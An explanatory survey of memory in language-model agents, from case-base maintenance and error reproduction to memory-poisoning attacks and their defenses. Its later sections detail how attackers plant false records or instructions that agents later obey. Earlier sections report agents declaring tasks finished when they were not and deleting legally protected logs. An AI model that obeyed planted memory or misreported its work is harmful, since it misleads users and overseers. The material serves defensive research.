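Spammers constantly rewrite their messages to get past spam filters, so the filters have to keep changing too. *A Case-based Technique for Tracking Concept Drift in Spam Filtering* (Delany and colleagues, 2005) describes a filter that compares each email with stored examples. The researchers added new emails to the store and periodically reconsidered which features the filter should compare. The two kinds of update were effective in tracking the changes in spam.

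It is easy to forget the second kind of update, which changes how cases are described. If a new law protects only the records of customers under 18, adding recent cases won't help much until someone also adds the customer's age to each case's description. A spam filter's mistakes are also easier to catch than those of the agent on the servers, because people soon notice spam in their inboxes but may never notice a log that the company has kept too long.

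Another approach is to let old evidence count for less. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested this in a system that chooses among several ways of using past runs, based on how well each has worked on similar tasks. It weights each past result by

$$w = \mathrm{similarity} \times \gamma^{\,\mathrm{age}}$$

where age is roughly the number of results recorded since. The table shows how Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next model did with four values of $\gamma$.

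| $\gamma$ | Results until the weight halves | Household tasks solved | Shopping tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 88.7% | 48.7% |
| 0.998 | About 346 | 96.0% | 54.0% |
| 0.990 | About 69 | 87.3% | 44.7% |
| 0.980 | About 34 | 90.0% | 48.7% |

Slow fading worked best, but the scores don't change steadily with $\gamma$, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Fading is less suited to Case B than to a running estimate of what works, because a law stays in force however long ago anyone last mentioned it.

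### Which cases a store can afford to lose

Developers also delete cases that are still correct, because a large store is slow to search and offers more chances to retrieve the wrong case. In the 1990s the main worry was speed. A well-known rule from that time, due to Steven Minton, scored each stored item by the time it saved:

$$\text{Utility} = (\text{frequency of use} \times \text{average saving}) - \text{cost of matching}$$

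Minton's program could solve every problem from scratch and used stored knowledge only to go faster. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues say that even random deletion works quite well in many programs of this kind. But a purely case-based program can't solve problems from scratch, as Smyth and Keane (1995) point out in *Remembering To Forget*. If it deletes the only case that solves a certain kind of problem, it can no longer solve that kind of problem.

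A language-model agent is somewhere in between. It can work out again how to compress a log file, so a case about compression only saves it time, but it can't tell from the disk alone that the law protects the file.

To decide which cases are safe to delete, Smyth and Keane ask which stored problems each case could solve. For a case $c$ in the case base $C$, they define

$$\mathrm{Coverage}(c) = \{c' \in C : c \text{ can be adapted to solve } c'\}$$

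$$\mathrm{Reachable}(c) = \{c' \in C : c' \text{ can be adapted to solve } c\}$$

These sets lead to four types of case:

- **Pivotal:** No other stored case can solve this problem.
- **Auxiliary:** Another case can solve this problem, along with everything this case can solve and more.
- **Support:** The case belongs to a group whose members all solve the same problems, so the store needs only one of them.
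- **Spanning:** The case overlaps with areas that other cases cover, and it becomes necessary only if some of those cases disappear.

Suppose a store holds five cases with the following coverage.

| Case | Problems it can solve | Cases that can solve its problem | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | Pivotal |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 2 | Auxiliary |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 3 | Spanning |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | Support |
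| 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | Support |

Cases 1 and 4 together can solve all five problems, so the other three cases are unnecessary. If cases 4 and 5 were both deleted, case 3 could still solve problem 4, but no remaining case could solve problem 5.

Smyth and Keane's policy deletes auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only as a last resort. They tested it on a program that estimates house prices. The program started with 50 cases, enough to solve all 160 test problems, and learned new cases as it went, but it could hold at most 75. By the end, it could solve 86 percent of the problems with random deletion, 80 percent with Minton's rule, and 100 percent with Smyth and Keane's policy.

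Case B would be pivotal if no other case in the store could handle protected logs, and this policy would then protect it. But that depends on how the software decides whether a problem is solved. If it checks only for free disk space, deleting the logs counts as a solution on the payments server too. Case A would then appear to cover Case B, and the software could delete Case B as redundant.

The policy may also protect bad cases. *Competence Driven Case-Base Mining* finds that it is sensitive to noisy cases, presumably because a case with a wrong answer that no other case would produce looks just like a pivotal one. The policy also assumes that the stored cases are a fair sample of future problems. Leake and Wilson (2000), in *Remembering Why to Remember*, argue that the range of problems a store covers can be a poor guide to its performance, especially when some problems are much more common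 than others.

### Why pruning by use removes rare warnings

Many stores of lessons delete whatever seems least useful. Wang and colleagues built a version of one such system, AutoRefine, that scores each lesson by

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{uses}} \times \log(1 + \text{uses})$$

A lesson counts as used each time it appears in the agent's prompt for a task, and that use is a success if the agent completes the task. Every second round, the software deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the lessons used at least three times.

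Suppose an agent has used a lesson about clearing caches 40 times and succeeded in 20 of them, which gives the lesson a score of $0.5 \times \log 41 \approx 1.86$. It has used a lesson about legal retention four times and succeeded every time, which gives a score of $\log 5 \approx 1.61$. The software will therefore delete the retention lesson before the cache lesson, even though the retention lesson has never failed. The retention lesson was less likely to be deleted when it had been used only twice.

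Minton's rule would do much better if it counted the harm a case prevents instead of the time it saves. Suppose the retention correction matters for one full disk in 500 and prevents a loss of $1,000. It is then worth an average of $2 per full disk, while a routine fix that saves 50 cents of work on half of all full disks is worth only 25 cents. Someone has to enter the $1,000 figure, because when a warning works, the accident doesn't happen and the software has no loss to record.

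Smyth and Keane's policy is only a partial answer, because it is based on how many problems a case covers, not how serious they are. When a store is so full that a pivotal case must be deleted, one option they suggest is to delete the one with the least coverage, which could easily be a warning about a rare hazard.

### Unchecked decisions become precedents

Some stored cases were once right and went out of date, but a store can also fill up with cases that were never right, because an agent saves its own decisions and then treats them as precedents.

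*Case Provenance* (Leake and Whitehead, 2007) gives an example of a program that decides on loans of $20,000. The program starts with two decisions: a refusal for someone who earns $40,000 and an approval for someone who earns $125,000. For each new applicant, it copies the decision from the case with the nearest income, then saves the result as a new case. If three people earning $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 apply in that order, the program refuses all three, because the first is closest to the original refusal and each later applicant is closest to the one before. If they apply in the reverse order, the program approves the applicants who earn $100,000 and $80,000.

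If the program had compared everyone only with the two original decisions, it would have approved the applicant on $100,000 and refused the other two. It answered differently because it relied on decisions nobody had checked.

Language-model agents do something similar with text. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), Xiong, Lin and colleagues report that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output often closely resembles the stored output, which they call *experience-following*. This is useful when the stored output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent may repeat the error and save the result, leaving two bad cases for later searches to find.

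### How a deleted lesson comes back

Deleting a bad case or lesson might not be enough, because of a process that Wang and colleagues call *error reproduction*.

Suppose the agent on the servers writes the lesson "files in the export folder are temporary and safe to delete". Over the next month, it follows the lesson to free space on three disks, and the software records three successes. Then an engineer discovers that the export folder holds reports for the tax office, and deletes the lesson. The trajectories from those three runs are still in memory. When the software next prompts the model to draw lessons from past runs, the model reads that clearing the export folder fixed three disks, and it may write the same lesson again.

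Wang and colleagues write the chain as

$$s_{\text{parent}} \longrightarrow e_j \longrightarrow H \longrightarrow s_{\text{candidate}}$$

When an old lesson influences an agent's run, the software includes the record of that run among those the model uses to write its next lesson. An error can therefore return after the old lesson is deleted, in a new lesson written by a model that never saw the original.

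They also break down the probability that a single round of lesson-writing produces and saves a bad lesson in this way:

$$\Pr(\text{a bad lesson is written from exposed records and saved}) = q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

- $q$ is the probability that the records in $H$ include one made while a bad lesson was in the agent's prompt.
- $\alpha$ is the probability that the new lesson is bad, given such records.
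- $\eta$ is the probability that the software then saves it.

If $q$ is 0.3, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.8, the result is 12 percent per round. Deleting the original lesson doesn't remove the trajectories or any lessons already derived from them. To stop bad lessons from producing more bad lessons, the software could leave the affected trajectories out of $H$, which makes $q$ zero, or reject every bad lesson before saving it, which makes $\eta$ zero. Both require knowing which lessons are bad.

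### Using a lesson once and throwing it away

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Anti-Persistence, makes $\eta$ zero by never saving any lessons. It works in four steps:

1. The software saves the trajectory and outcome of every task.
2. For a new task, it looks up which way of using past runs has worked best on similar tasks. It can show the agent the runs themselves, extract patterns of action from successes, write a broader strategy from successes, or write warnings from failures.
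3. It retrieves up to five suitable runs, plus one success for contrast if it is writing warnings, and prepares the guidance.
4. The agent attempts the task. The software saves the new trajectory and deletes the guidance.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up example. An agent in a simulated household has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. The software retrieves three failures on similar tasks. In one, the agent tried to heat a tomato it hadn't picked up. The model writes three warnings, including one against heating an object the agent isn't holding. The agent succeeds in six steps. The software then discards the warnings, and the model will write new ones for the next task.

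Wang and colleagues tested the method with three models on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The table shows the average success rate on separate test tasks after the last round.

| What the agent kept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Trajectories and lessons | 49.3% |
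| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Trajectories, with temporary lessons for each task | 59.9% |

Stored lessons scored higher than no memory on average, but stored trajectories scored higher still, and adding lessons to the trajectories lowered the score. Anti-Persistence had the highest score in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. It also averaged the fewest model calls of the four memory designs, partly because it sometimes shows the agent past runs without writing any guidance.

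A second test shows the harm of keeping the lessons more directly. Two versions of the system wrote guidance for each task and used it, but only one saved it for later tasks.

| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance saved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

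Saving the guidance hurt performance in every combination. It hurt the weaker model much more, perhaps because that model writes worse lessons or is worse at ignoring bad ones.

### Do errors really reproduce?

These results show that keeping lessons lowered success, but not that errors reproduced through trajectories. The agents may have reused bad lessons directly.

To see whether bad lessons led to new bad ones, Wang and colleagues traced which stored lessons were in the prompt when the agent produced each trajectory, and which trajectories led to each new lesson. They flagged a lesson as bad if tasks that used it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than tasks that didn't. In most of the six combinations of model and task, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 points.

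Error reproduction would produce this pattern, but Wang and colleagues don't call it proof. A lesson about hard tasks will look bad because the tasks are hard, and so will lessons derived from those tasks. The researchers also don't report how many lessons were in each group, and they hadn't rechecked the totals against the detailed logs.

In another test, an agent received skills written for 30 tasks in simulated apps. It solved 23 percent of the tasks with no skills, 40 percent with correct ones and 20 percent with deliberately wrong ones, so the wrong skills did surprisingly little immediate harm. The test had only one round, so it couldn't show whether the errors would have come back.

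Checking lessons before saving them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson, the success rate of a memory that held only lessons rose from 38.7 to 46.0 percent on the shopping tasks. But when Wang and colleagues permanently added the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence, the success rate of Anti-Persistence fell from 56.0 to 44.0 percent. A lesson can pass a check and still be unhelpful for most of the tasks it is retrieved for.

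Anti-Persistence doesn't fully prevent bad advice from coming back either. Temporary guidance still shapes the trajectory, which the software saves. On the servers, the software could keep generating the bad advice about the export folder from the same three runs, as long as they are recorded as successes. The engineer would also have to correct the recorded outcomes of those runs.

The engineer's explanation in Case B is general advice, like the guidance that Anti-Persistence discards, but the model didn't infer it. The explanation is part of what happened, and nobody could reconstruct it from the commands and disk readings, so a sensible version of the method would keep the engineer's words with the trajectory and discard only the rules that the model derives from them.

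### Tracing everything a bad case has influenced

The engineer has to find the three runs before correcting their outcomes. This is much easier if the software records *provenance*, meaning where each case or lesson came from and which earlier ones influenced it. This record can also help trace deliberate tampering.

Leake and Whitehead wanted provenance because feedback often arrives late or never. They mention a help desk that got a response from fewer than 8 percent of its users. By the time someone reports that a case is wrong, the program may have built other cases on it. Their system records which case each new case came from. When an expert corrects a case, the software uses the corrected version to redo the solutions of the cases built from it, then does the same for the cases built from those.

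They tested this on programs that estimated Boston house prices and the ages of abalone, a kind of shellfish. Each program held 100 cases and saved its own answers as new ones. After each of 200 problems, the researchers corrected one randomly chosen stored case. With the best methods, passing the correction on to related cases reduced average error by 12 to 17 percent compared with fixing that case alone.

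Choosing which case to check made a much bigger difference. Each adaptation added some error, so the cases furthest from a verified answer were usually the least accurate. When the expert always corrected the case with the longest chain of adaptations, the error was 75 percent lower for the abalone and 82 percent lower for the houses than when the expert corrected cases at random. The programs used very simple adaptation methods, though, and Leake and Whitehead expect less benefit for a program that adapts cases accurately.

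In *Using Case Provenance to Propagate Feedback to Cases and Adaptations*, Leake and Dial (2008) sent corrections from a bad case both to the cases it came from and to the cases derived from it. This produced lower errors than sending them in only one direction, and it helped most when the case base was poor to begin with.

They also used provenance to find bad adaptation rules. When an answer was wrong, the software divided the blame among the rules that produced it, assigning less to rules further back in the chain. In a test with 272 automatically generated rules for estimating house prices, removing the rules ranked lowest by this method improved accuracy more than removing rules at random. A language-model agent has few explicit adaptation rules, but engineers could use the same method to look for a faulty prompt, such as one that keeps turning sound runs into overly broad lessons.

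In the server example, sending corrections backward could change an earlier case that was right. Suppose the agent deleted the payment logs in Case B because it had retrieved Case A. Case A is still correct, because nothing protected the build server logs that the agent deleted in it. If the software automatically changed Case A to match the correction, the agent would start archiving worthless files. A wrong price estimate often points to a wrong price in the case it was based on, but the agent's mistake in Case B was applying a good case where it didn't fit. The software could pass the correction forward and only flag the earlier case for a person to review.

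Provenance is also less precise in a language-model agent. The software can record which lessons were in the prompt, but not which of them influenced the agent. WikiTrace, for example, shows the agent every lesson at the start of a task, so every new run would count as a descendant of every lesson. Asking the agent to name the lessons it relied on would narrow the list, but its answer might be wrong.

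### Cleaning the record when the damage remains

If the engineer removes the bad lesson and everything derived from it, that still doesn't restore the deleted tax reports. Software that cleans up an agent's history can make the problem worse by removing the evidence that something needs repair.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this by freezing agents partway through filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, after they had entered a wrong value. The researchers made four versions of the agent's history but left the grid unchanged. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from 319 such points, and the researchers measured how many of the next few squares that still needed the right value ended up correct.

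| History given to the model | Squares correct |
|---|---|
| Unedited, with the error | 50.1% |
| With the error and a note containing no useful information | 50.6% |
| With the error and a note that identified it and gave the right value | 65.8% |
| Changed to show that the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The last two versions both contain the right value, but only the truthful note helped. The cleaned-up history did more harm than leaving the error in view, perhaps because nothing prompted the model to return to a square that appeared finished. That can't be the whole explanation, since most of the loss was on other squares.

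The comparison between the two edits isn't entirely fair. The note appeared as a message from the user, while the false entry appeared as the agent's own action, and a model may give more weight to user messages. Most runs also ended by reaching the 24-step limit. But neither the wording of the note nor its source can explain why the agent did worse with the cleaned-up history than with the unedited one.

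In a separate set of runs, a note that gave only the correct value provided most of the benefit. A note that identified the mistake but didn't give the correct value had no clear effect, which is another reason to store what the agent should have done.

A second experiment varied the actual result of an action as well as the record of it. After the agent wrote to a database in a set of simulated apps, the researchers either kept the change or undid it, and the history showed a message reporting either success or failure. The table shows how often the two models went on to complete the whole task.

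| Message in the history | The change was missing | The change was there |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did better when the message was true. A false report of success lowered performance by 17 percentage points, and a false report of failure lowered it by about 10. Six of the eight models tested showed a clear effect in the same direction. The failure message was also more explicit, with a statement that no data had changed, which may explain part of the difference.

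This is also a small test of whether agents notice when a record no longer matches the world. When the history wrongly said a request had succeeded, the two models repeated it in 53 percent of runs, compared with 10 percent when the change was really there, so they noticed the problem often but far from always. When the history wrongly reported failure in tasks where the original request had added a row to a database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51 percent of runs, which on a payments server could mean paying a bill twice.

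Agents can create such mismatches on their own. Pakhomov and colleagues took their frozen grids from a larger set of runs in which agents declared 1,074 tasks finished. In 393 of these, the grid still held a wrong value that the agent's history listed as successfully entered. An agent that saved those runs as successes would store errors.

This study is in some tension with Gumaan's finding that the text of a failed action can lead small models to repeat it. A record that describes the mistake but leaves out the failed command may satisfy both concerns. For the export folder, the record could state that the agent removed tax reports it should have kept, and that nobody has restored them yet. If the software instead rewrote the history to show that the agent had archived the reports, an agent helping with the next tax return would search the archive for files that aren't there.

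## How can someone exploit an agent's reliance on past cases?

False records in an agent's memory can come from an attacker as well as from the agent's own mistakes. An attacker can plant records, or influence which ones the agent keeps, so that it later retrieves them and acts wrongly. Researchers call this *memory poisoning*. Suppose the agent on the company's servers had a false record of the engineer approving the deletion of payment logs. The next time the payments server's disk filled up, the agent would find an almost perfectly matching precedent.

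Poisoning a case base with false records exploits the same features that make it useful. Agents retrieve records that resemble the current task, so a false record that looks like a common task comes up often. Agents also tend to copy whatever seems to have worked before. A record can outlast the email or web page it came from by months, so the attacker needs to succeed only once. In *MemoryGraft*, an early demonstration, Srivastava and He (2025) mixed 10 false success stories with 100 harmless records, and the 10 made up 48 percent of what an agent retrieved for ordinary tasks. They didn't measure whether the agent then behaved differently, and the attack needed an agent that runs code it finds in documents.

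### What an attacker might control

Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, classify attacks by which part of the memory process the attacker controls. They tested each kind on six language models. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates when the models chose among listed actions.

| What the attacker controls | Example on the servers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The stored content | The store holds an invented rule that payment logs are safe to delete | 20.4–90.6% |
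| The evidence behind a lesson | False reports of past runs lead the agent to write that rule itself | 19.1–78.5% |
| How widely a lesson seems to apply | True records from build servers lead to a rule for every server | 46.9–71.3% |
| Which experiences the store keeps | Case A stays and Case B goes | 52.4–84.3% |
| The order in which the agent processes them | The agent reads Case B first and many approved deletions afterward | 37.1–95.1% |

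In the last three rows, every record can be true. The agent still ends up with a bad lesson, because the lesson depends on more than the truth of each record. Pan and colleagues write the memory as

$$M = F_\theta(\Phi(S, \tau))$$

where $S$ is the set of experiences kept, $\tau$ is their order, $\Phi$ turns them into a history, and $F_\theta$ is the process that turns the history into memory. An attacker can change $M$ by changing only $S$ or only $\tau$.

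For example, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent chose the right action on 29 percent of questions after learning from the attacker's selection of experiences, compared with 96 percent after learning from all of them. In the test of ordering, it was right 42 percent of the time with the attacker's order and 78 percent with random orders.

An attack counted only if it changed an answer that the agent had got right both without memory and with normally formed memory. The rates therefore measure how easily an attacker with this control can mislead an agent, not how often anyone gets such control. To write directly to the store, an attacker must break in or find a badly protected shared memory. Supplying false evidence is easier, since agents constantly read outside text. Pan and colleagues set the selection and the order themselves, and it is unclear how an outsider could do so in practice.

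### How often a planted record changes behavior

In two other studies, the attacker has more realistic access. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) assumes an outsider who can't see or edit the agent's memory but can influence something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The paper tests two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B model.

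OpenClaw stored the planted content in 34 percent of tests, and 17 percent of the stored entries influenced a later session. For Hermes, the figures were 67 and 65 percent. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for Hermes. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent runs a search.

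One type of attack used invented records of past successes, the closest equivalent to false cases. OpenClaw stored 32 percent of these records, and 12 percent of those it stored influenced a later session. For Hermes, the figures were 73 and 35 percent.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted text through longer series of tasks. The attacker controls part of a single tool result, such as one document, and does nothing after that. The table shows the results for five memory systems used with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. For the last column, an automated process tuned the planted text to each memory system.

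| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks on which the agent obeyed it | The same, with tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Four of the systems almost always stored the text, so the main differences arose after storage. Graphiti, for instance, stores whole episodes but retrieves short facts extracted from them. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts did not include the planted instruction.

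The planted text also spread. When an agent obeyed it, the software could save that session as a new record containing the same instruction. With the untuned text, 18 to 40 percent of later tasks that retrieved any planted material retrieved at least one of these new records. Deleting the original record would leave them in place, much as deleting a bad lesson leaves the runs it influenced.

A large store of ordinary records gave some protection, because the planted text was then only one of many records the agent could draw on. When the memory already held about 50 earlier conversations, agents obeyed the text on at most 5.3 percent of later tasks. That highest rate was for Memora, where the agent still obeyed at least once in 45 percent of runs, which matters because an attacker may want only one wrong payment.

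People have already tried this outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a user clicks the button, the instructions tell the user's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but the number that worked is unknown. Dash and colleagues also cite reports of memory poisoning involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock.

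### Why filters miss harmless-looking records

Screening each record for malicious content before saving it can miss false statements that look harmless. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested a four-stage filter from the author's own company, which caught 83 percent of instructions hidden in outside content. But the filter let through all 360 false statements that Karunanidhi planted as ordinary conversation, such as a wrong count of a user's playlists. These made up only 1.2 percent of the memory, yet the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85 to 30 percent.

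A better filter of the same kind probably wouldn't help much, because such a statement's only flaw is that it is false, and the software can't detect that from the text alone. Likewise, an invented approval for deleting logs could read exactly like the genuine Case A.

Dash and colleagues found a similar gap in filters designed to catch hidden instructions. The best one detected 84 percent of attacks with telltale wording but only 43 percent of those without it. Retraining another filter on examples of memory poisoning raised its detection rate for attacks without telltale wording from 18 to 47 percent, but also caused more false alarms.

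Screening records one at a time is even less useful when the harm comes from combining them. In Pan and colleagues' tests on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a keyword filter had no effect on the average attack success rate of 58.8 percent, and a language model acting as a judge reduced it only to 57.5 percent. In *MemPoison* (2026), Yang and colleagues similarly found that filters admitted records that became harmful only when an agent retrieved them together.

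In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four such defenses on harmless conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy. Together they increased the text the model processed by 4.5 percent. However, one of them withheld at least one memory on 15 percent of questions, and an audit of 50 withheld memories found a good reason for withholding only two.

### Tracking where each record came from

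Software can't easily check whether a record is true, but it can track who supplied it. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested this with a simulated office assistant that paid invoices and sent reports over 60 sessions. The attacker controlled some of the documents the assistant read. In one version, the software labeled each memory as trusted or untrusted and showed the label to the model. In another, it also enforced the labels, so an untrusted memory couldn't trigger a payment or data transfer unless the user confirmed it. The table shows how often a planted item later caused a wrong action.

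| Model | No defense | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were enough for four of the models. They had little effect on Llama, where enforcement made the biggest difference. The remaining 5 percent came from a simulated user who approved one in ten bad requests. When the user approved half of them, the rate for Llama rose to 15 percent, so the defense depends on people reading what they confirm.

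Enforcement also interrupted the user when nobody was attacking. Suppliers do send new account details by email, and the assistant had to check each such fact with the user the first time it mattered. The 105 requests included 15 of these facts, so the assistant could complete only 86 percent of requests without involving the user. The number of checks depends on the number of outside facts, because once the user confirms a fact, the software treats it as the user's own statement.

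Showing the labels without enforcing them made the careful models ask the user for help more often. The software merged the user's answers with untrusted notes on the same topic and labeled the result untrusted, so the assistant asked again. Gemini completed only 70 percent of requests without help.

These results may be too favorable, since Motwani used simple planted texts that were not designed to get around the defense. An attacker might also forge a record's source. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), scoring records by source kept the attack success rate at zero, but the rate rose to 30 percent when the attacker forged the origin and planted fifteen records.

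Digital signatures make records harder to forge. In *SMSR* (2026), the software signed each record before saving it and ignored any record without a valid signature. This stopped every unsigned planted record, including fluent policy text that always got past a content filter. False records with a valid signature still reached the model. If the agent reads a false document and writes a lesson from it, the software may sign that lesson.

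Another option is to let untrusted records compete but rank them lower. Karunanidhi's system adds a bonus for trust to the similarity score. A trusted record stays ahead of an untrusted one as long as the untrusted record's advantage in similarity, $\Delta_{\text{sem}}$, satisfies

$$\Delta_{\text{sem}} < \frac{w_t \times 0.7}{w_s}$$

where $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the weights on trust and similarity, and 0.7 is the difference in trust between the two records. With the product's default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the limit was 0.175. The planted statements had an advantage of about 0.32, so the defense did almost nothing.

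Raising the limit to 0.544 improved accuracy under attack from 30 to 47.5 percent. But when Karunanidhi labeled the genuine answers as untrusted and removed the attacker, accuracy fell from 86 to 4 percent, because the true records no longer ranked high enough for the agent to see them. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources, but hasn't tested that.

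Source tracking works well for the engineer's corrections because they arrive through a channel the company controls. The agent's own lessons are harder to classify because the agent reads log files and error messages, and outsiders can influence some of that text.

### Checking whether the records agree

A defense called A-MemGuard compares the retrieved records to look for any that conflict with the consensus. In Pan and colleagues' tests, it reduced the attacks' average success rate from 58.8 to 50.6 percent. Almost all of the improvement came from attacks on the order of experiences, where the rate fell from 56.8 to 21.4 percent. When the attacker controlled which experiences the store kept, the rate rose slightly, from 68.9 to 69.9 percent, which makes sense because an attacker who chooses the records can make them agree. The defense also caused errors on 2.4 percent of questions that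 the agent had answered correctly with a clean memory.

A consensus check, like Dong and Shang's rule of discarding outliers, could suppress a lone correction such as Case B even when nobody is attacking.

### Weakening suspicious records

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, describe a way to repair a memory after someone has poisoned it. Their system, DREAM, gives every record a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its similarity score by that weight. It then repeats these steps between tasks:

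1. It adds a little random noise to each record's embedding.
2. It scores how stable the embedding is, using its similarity to the noisy copy and how much closer that copy is to the original than to the average record.
3. It marks a record as suspicious if its score is unusually low for the store.
4. It lowers the weight of suspicious records and raises the weight of stable ones that have proved useful.

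Liu and colleagues tested DREAM against two known attacks. The first places records with a hidden trigger directly in the memory, so the attacker needs access to it. The second attack plants records through ordinary requests, so any user of a shared agent could attempt it. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded with GPT-5.4 mini.

| Attack and task | No defense | A-MemGuard | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
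| Hidden trigger, hospital records | 100% | 65.2% | 2.1% |
| Hidden trigger, general questions | 60.0% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary requests, hospital records | 90.7% | 14.4% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary requests, general questions | 90.8% | 68.6% | 12.0% |

In the first test, accuracy on normal requests rose from 71 to 85 percent. DREAM also took 53 percent less time than A-MemGuard and used 38 percent fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

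The results are impressive, but the method assumes that only a small share of the records are malicious and that their embeddings behave unusually. The noise test doesn't check whether a record is true, so a false record with an ordinary embedding could pass it. Attackers who know about the test could try to write such records.

The method may also weaken good records that the agent rarely needs. A record that isn't both stable and useful fades according to

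$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\, e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_0\,(1 + k s)(1 - c)$$

where $s$ measures suspicion, $c$ measures past usefulness, and $\lambda_0$ and $k$ are settings. Suppose nothing about Case B is suspicious ($s = 0$), but the agent has never needed it ($c = 0$). With $\lambda_0 = 0.4$, the best setting for the hospital records, Case B would lose a third of its weight in each round and have about 14 percent left after five.

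If the software has tracked sources, an engineer who discovers a malicious document can instead remove everything that came from it. Motwani tried this at the end of each run. None of the planted items that the assistant had saved remained when the software used source labels, compared with 67 to 93 percent without labels, depending on the model.

Removing records by source can also delete good ones. Motwani's software links everything the model writes in a session to any outside document the model has already read in that session. If the agent had read a poisoned log file shortly before the engineer corrected the agent in Case B, removing everything linked to that file would also remove the lesson the agent wrote about legal retention. The engineer's message would survive if the software had stored it separately as a trusted statement.

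## Are stored cases better than written rules or retraining?

Attackers can plant false records because an agent keeps adding to its own case base. They would usually find it harder to change the agent's standing instructions, which only the company's staff can edit, or the model's weights. The engineer in Case B could therefore have protected the correction better by writing a rule, such as "archive any logs that the law protects", or by retraining the model. Both options also have drawbacks.

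| | Stored case | Written rule | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | About a minute | Minutes to write, longer to test | As long as it takes to collect examples, train and test |
| How to inspect it | Read the record | Read the rule | Test the model's behavior |
| How to undo it | Correct the record and whatever it has influenced | Edit the rule | Restore the old weights or train again |
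| In a situation nobody foresaw | Helps if the search finds it and its reason still holds | Helps if the wording happens to fit | May carry over, but nobody can tell without testing |
| Under pressure | The agent may decide it doesn't apply | The agent may argue its way around the wording | The agent has nothing to look up, but attacks can still succeed |

An agent under pressure is least likely to break a rule when separate software enforces it, as in the Organizational Control Layer, because the software blocks the command no matter how the agent justifies it. This works only for rules that software can check.

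Corrections made by retraining are the hardest to revise. *Spica* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out that when people's values change, updating a trained model often means retraining it completely. It adds that researchers have little understanding of how well a model has absorbed the values it was trained on.

Cases and rules are text, so a company can keep them when it switches models, but the new model may not benefit from them. In *Can LLMs Reason with Case-Based Structure*, McConomy, Bond and colleagues gave three models the same library of 87 patterns of AI risk and asked which ones applied to ten real estate projects. One version of the prompt required the model to check every condition of a pattern against quoted evidence. With that prompt, the share of an expert's chosen risks that xAI's Grok found rose from 53 to 83 percent. GPT-4o did not improve, and DeepSeek R1 reached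 its output limit before answering. The expert was the lead author, but chose the risks before seeing any model's output.

### Detailed rules or a few examples?

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of rules and cases under pressure. It starts from *deliberative alignment*, a method OpenAI developed for its o-series models, in which a model reasons about written safety rules before it answers. To create the training data, developers give a model a request and the relevant rules, and the model writes an analysis and a response. Another model scores the results. The developers then train on the best ones with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to reason about the rules without being shown them.

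Jin and colleagues suspected that detailed rules make a model rigid. In their example, an instructor wants students to attack a simple practice website that the instructor runs. A model with a rule against helping with cyberattacks would probably refuse to help, although the request is harmless.

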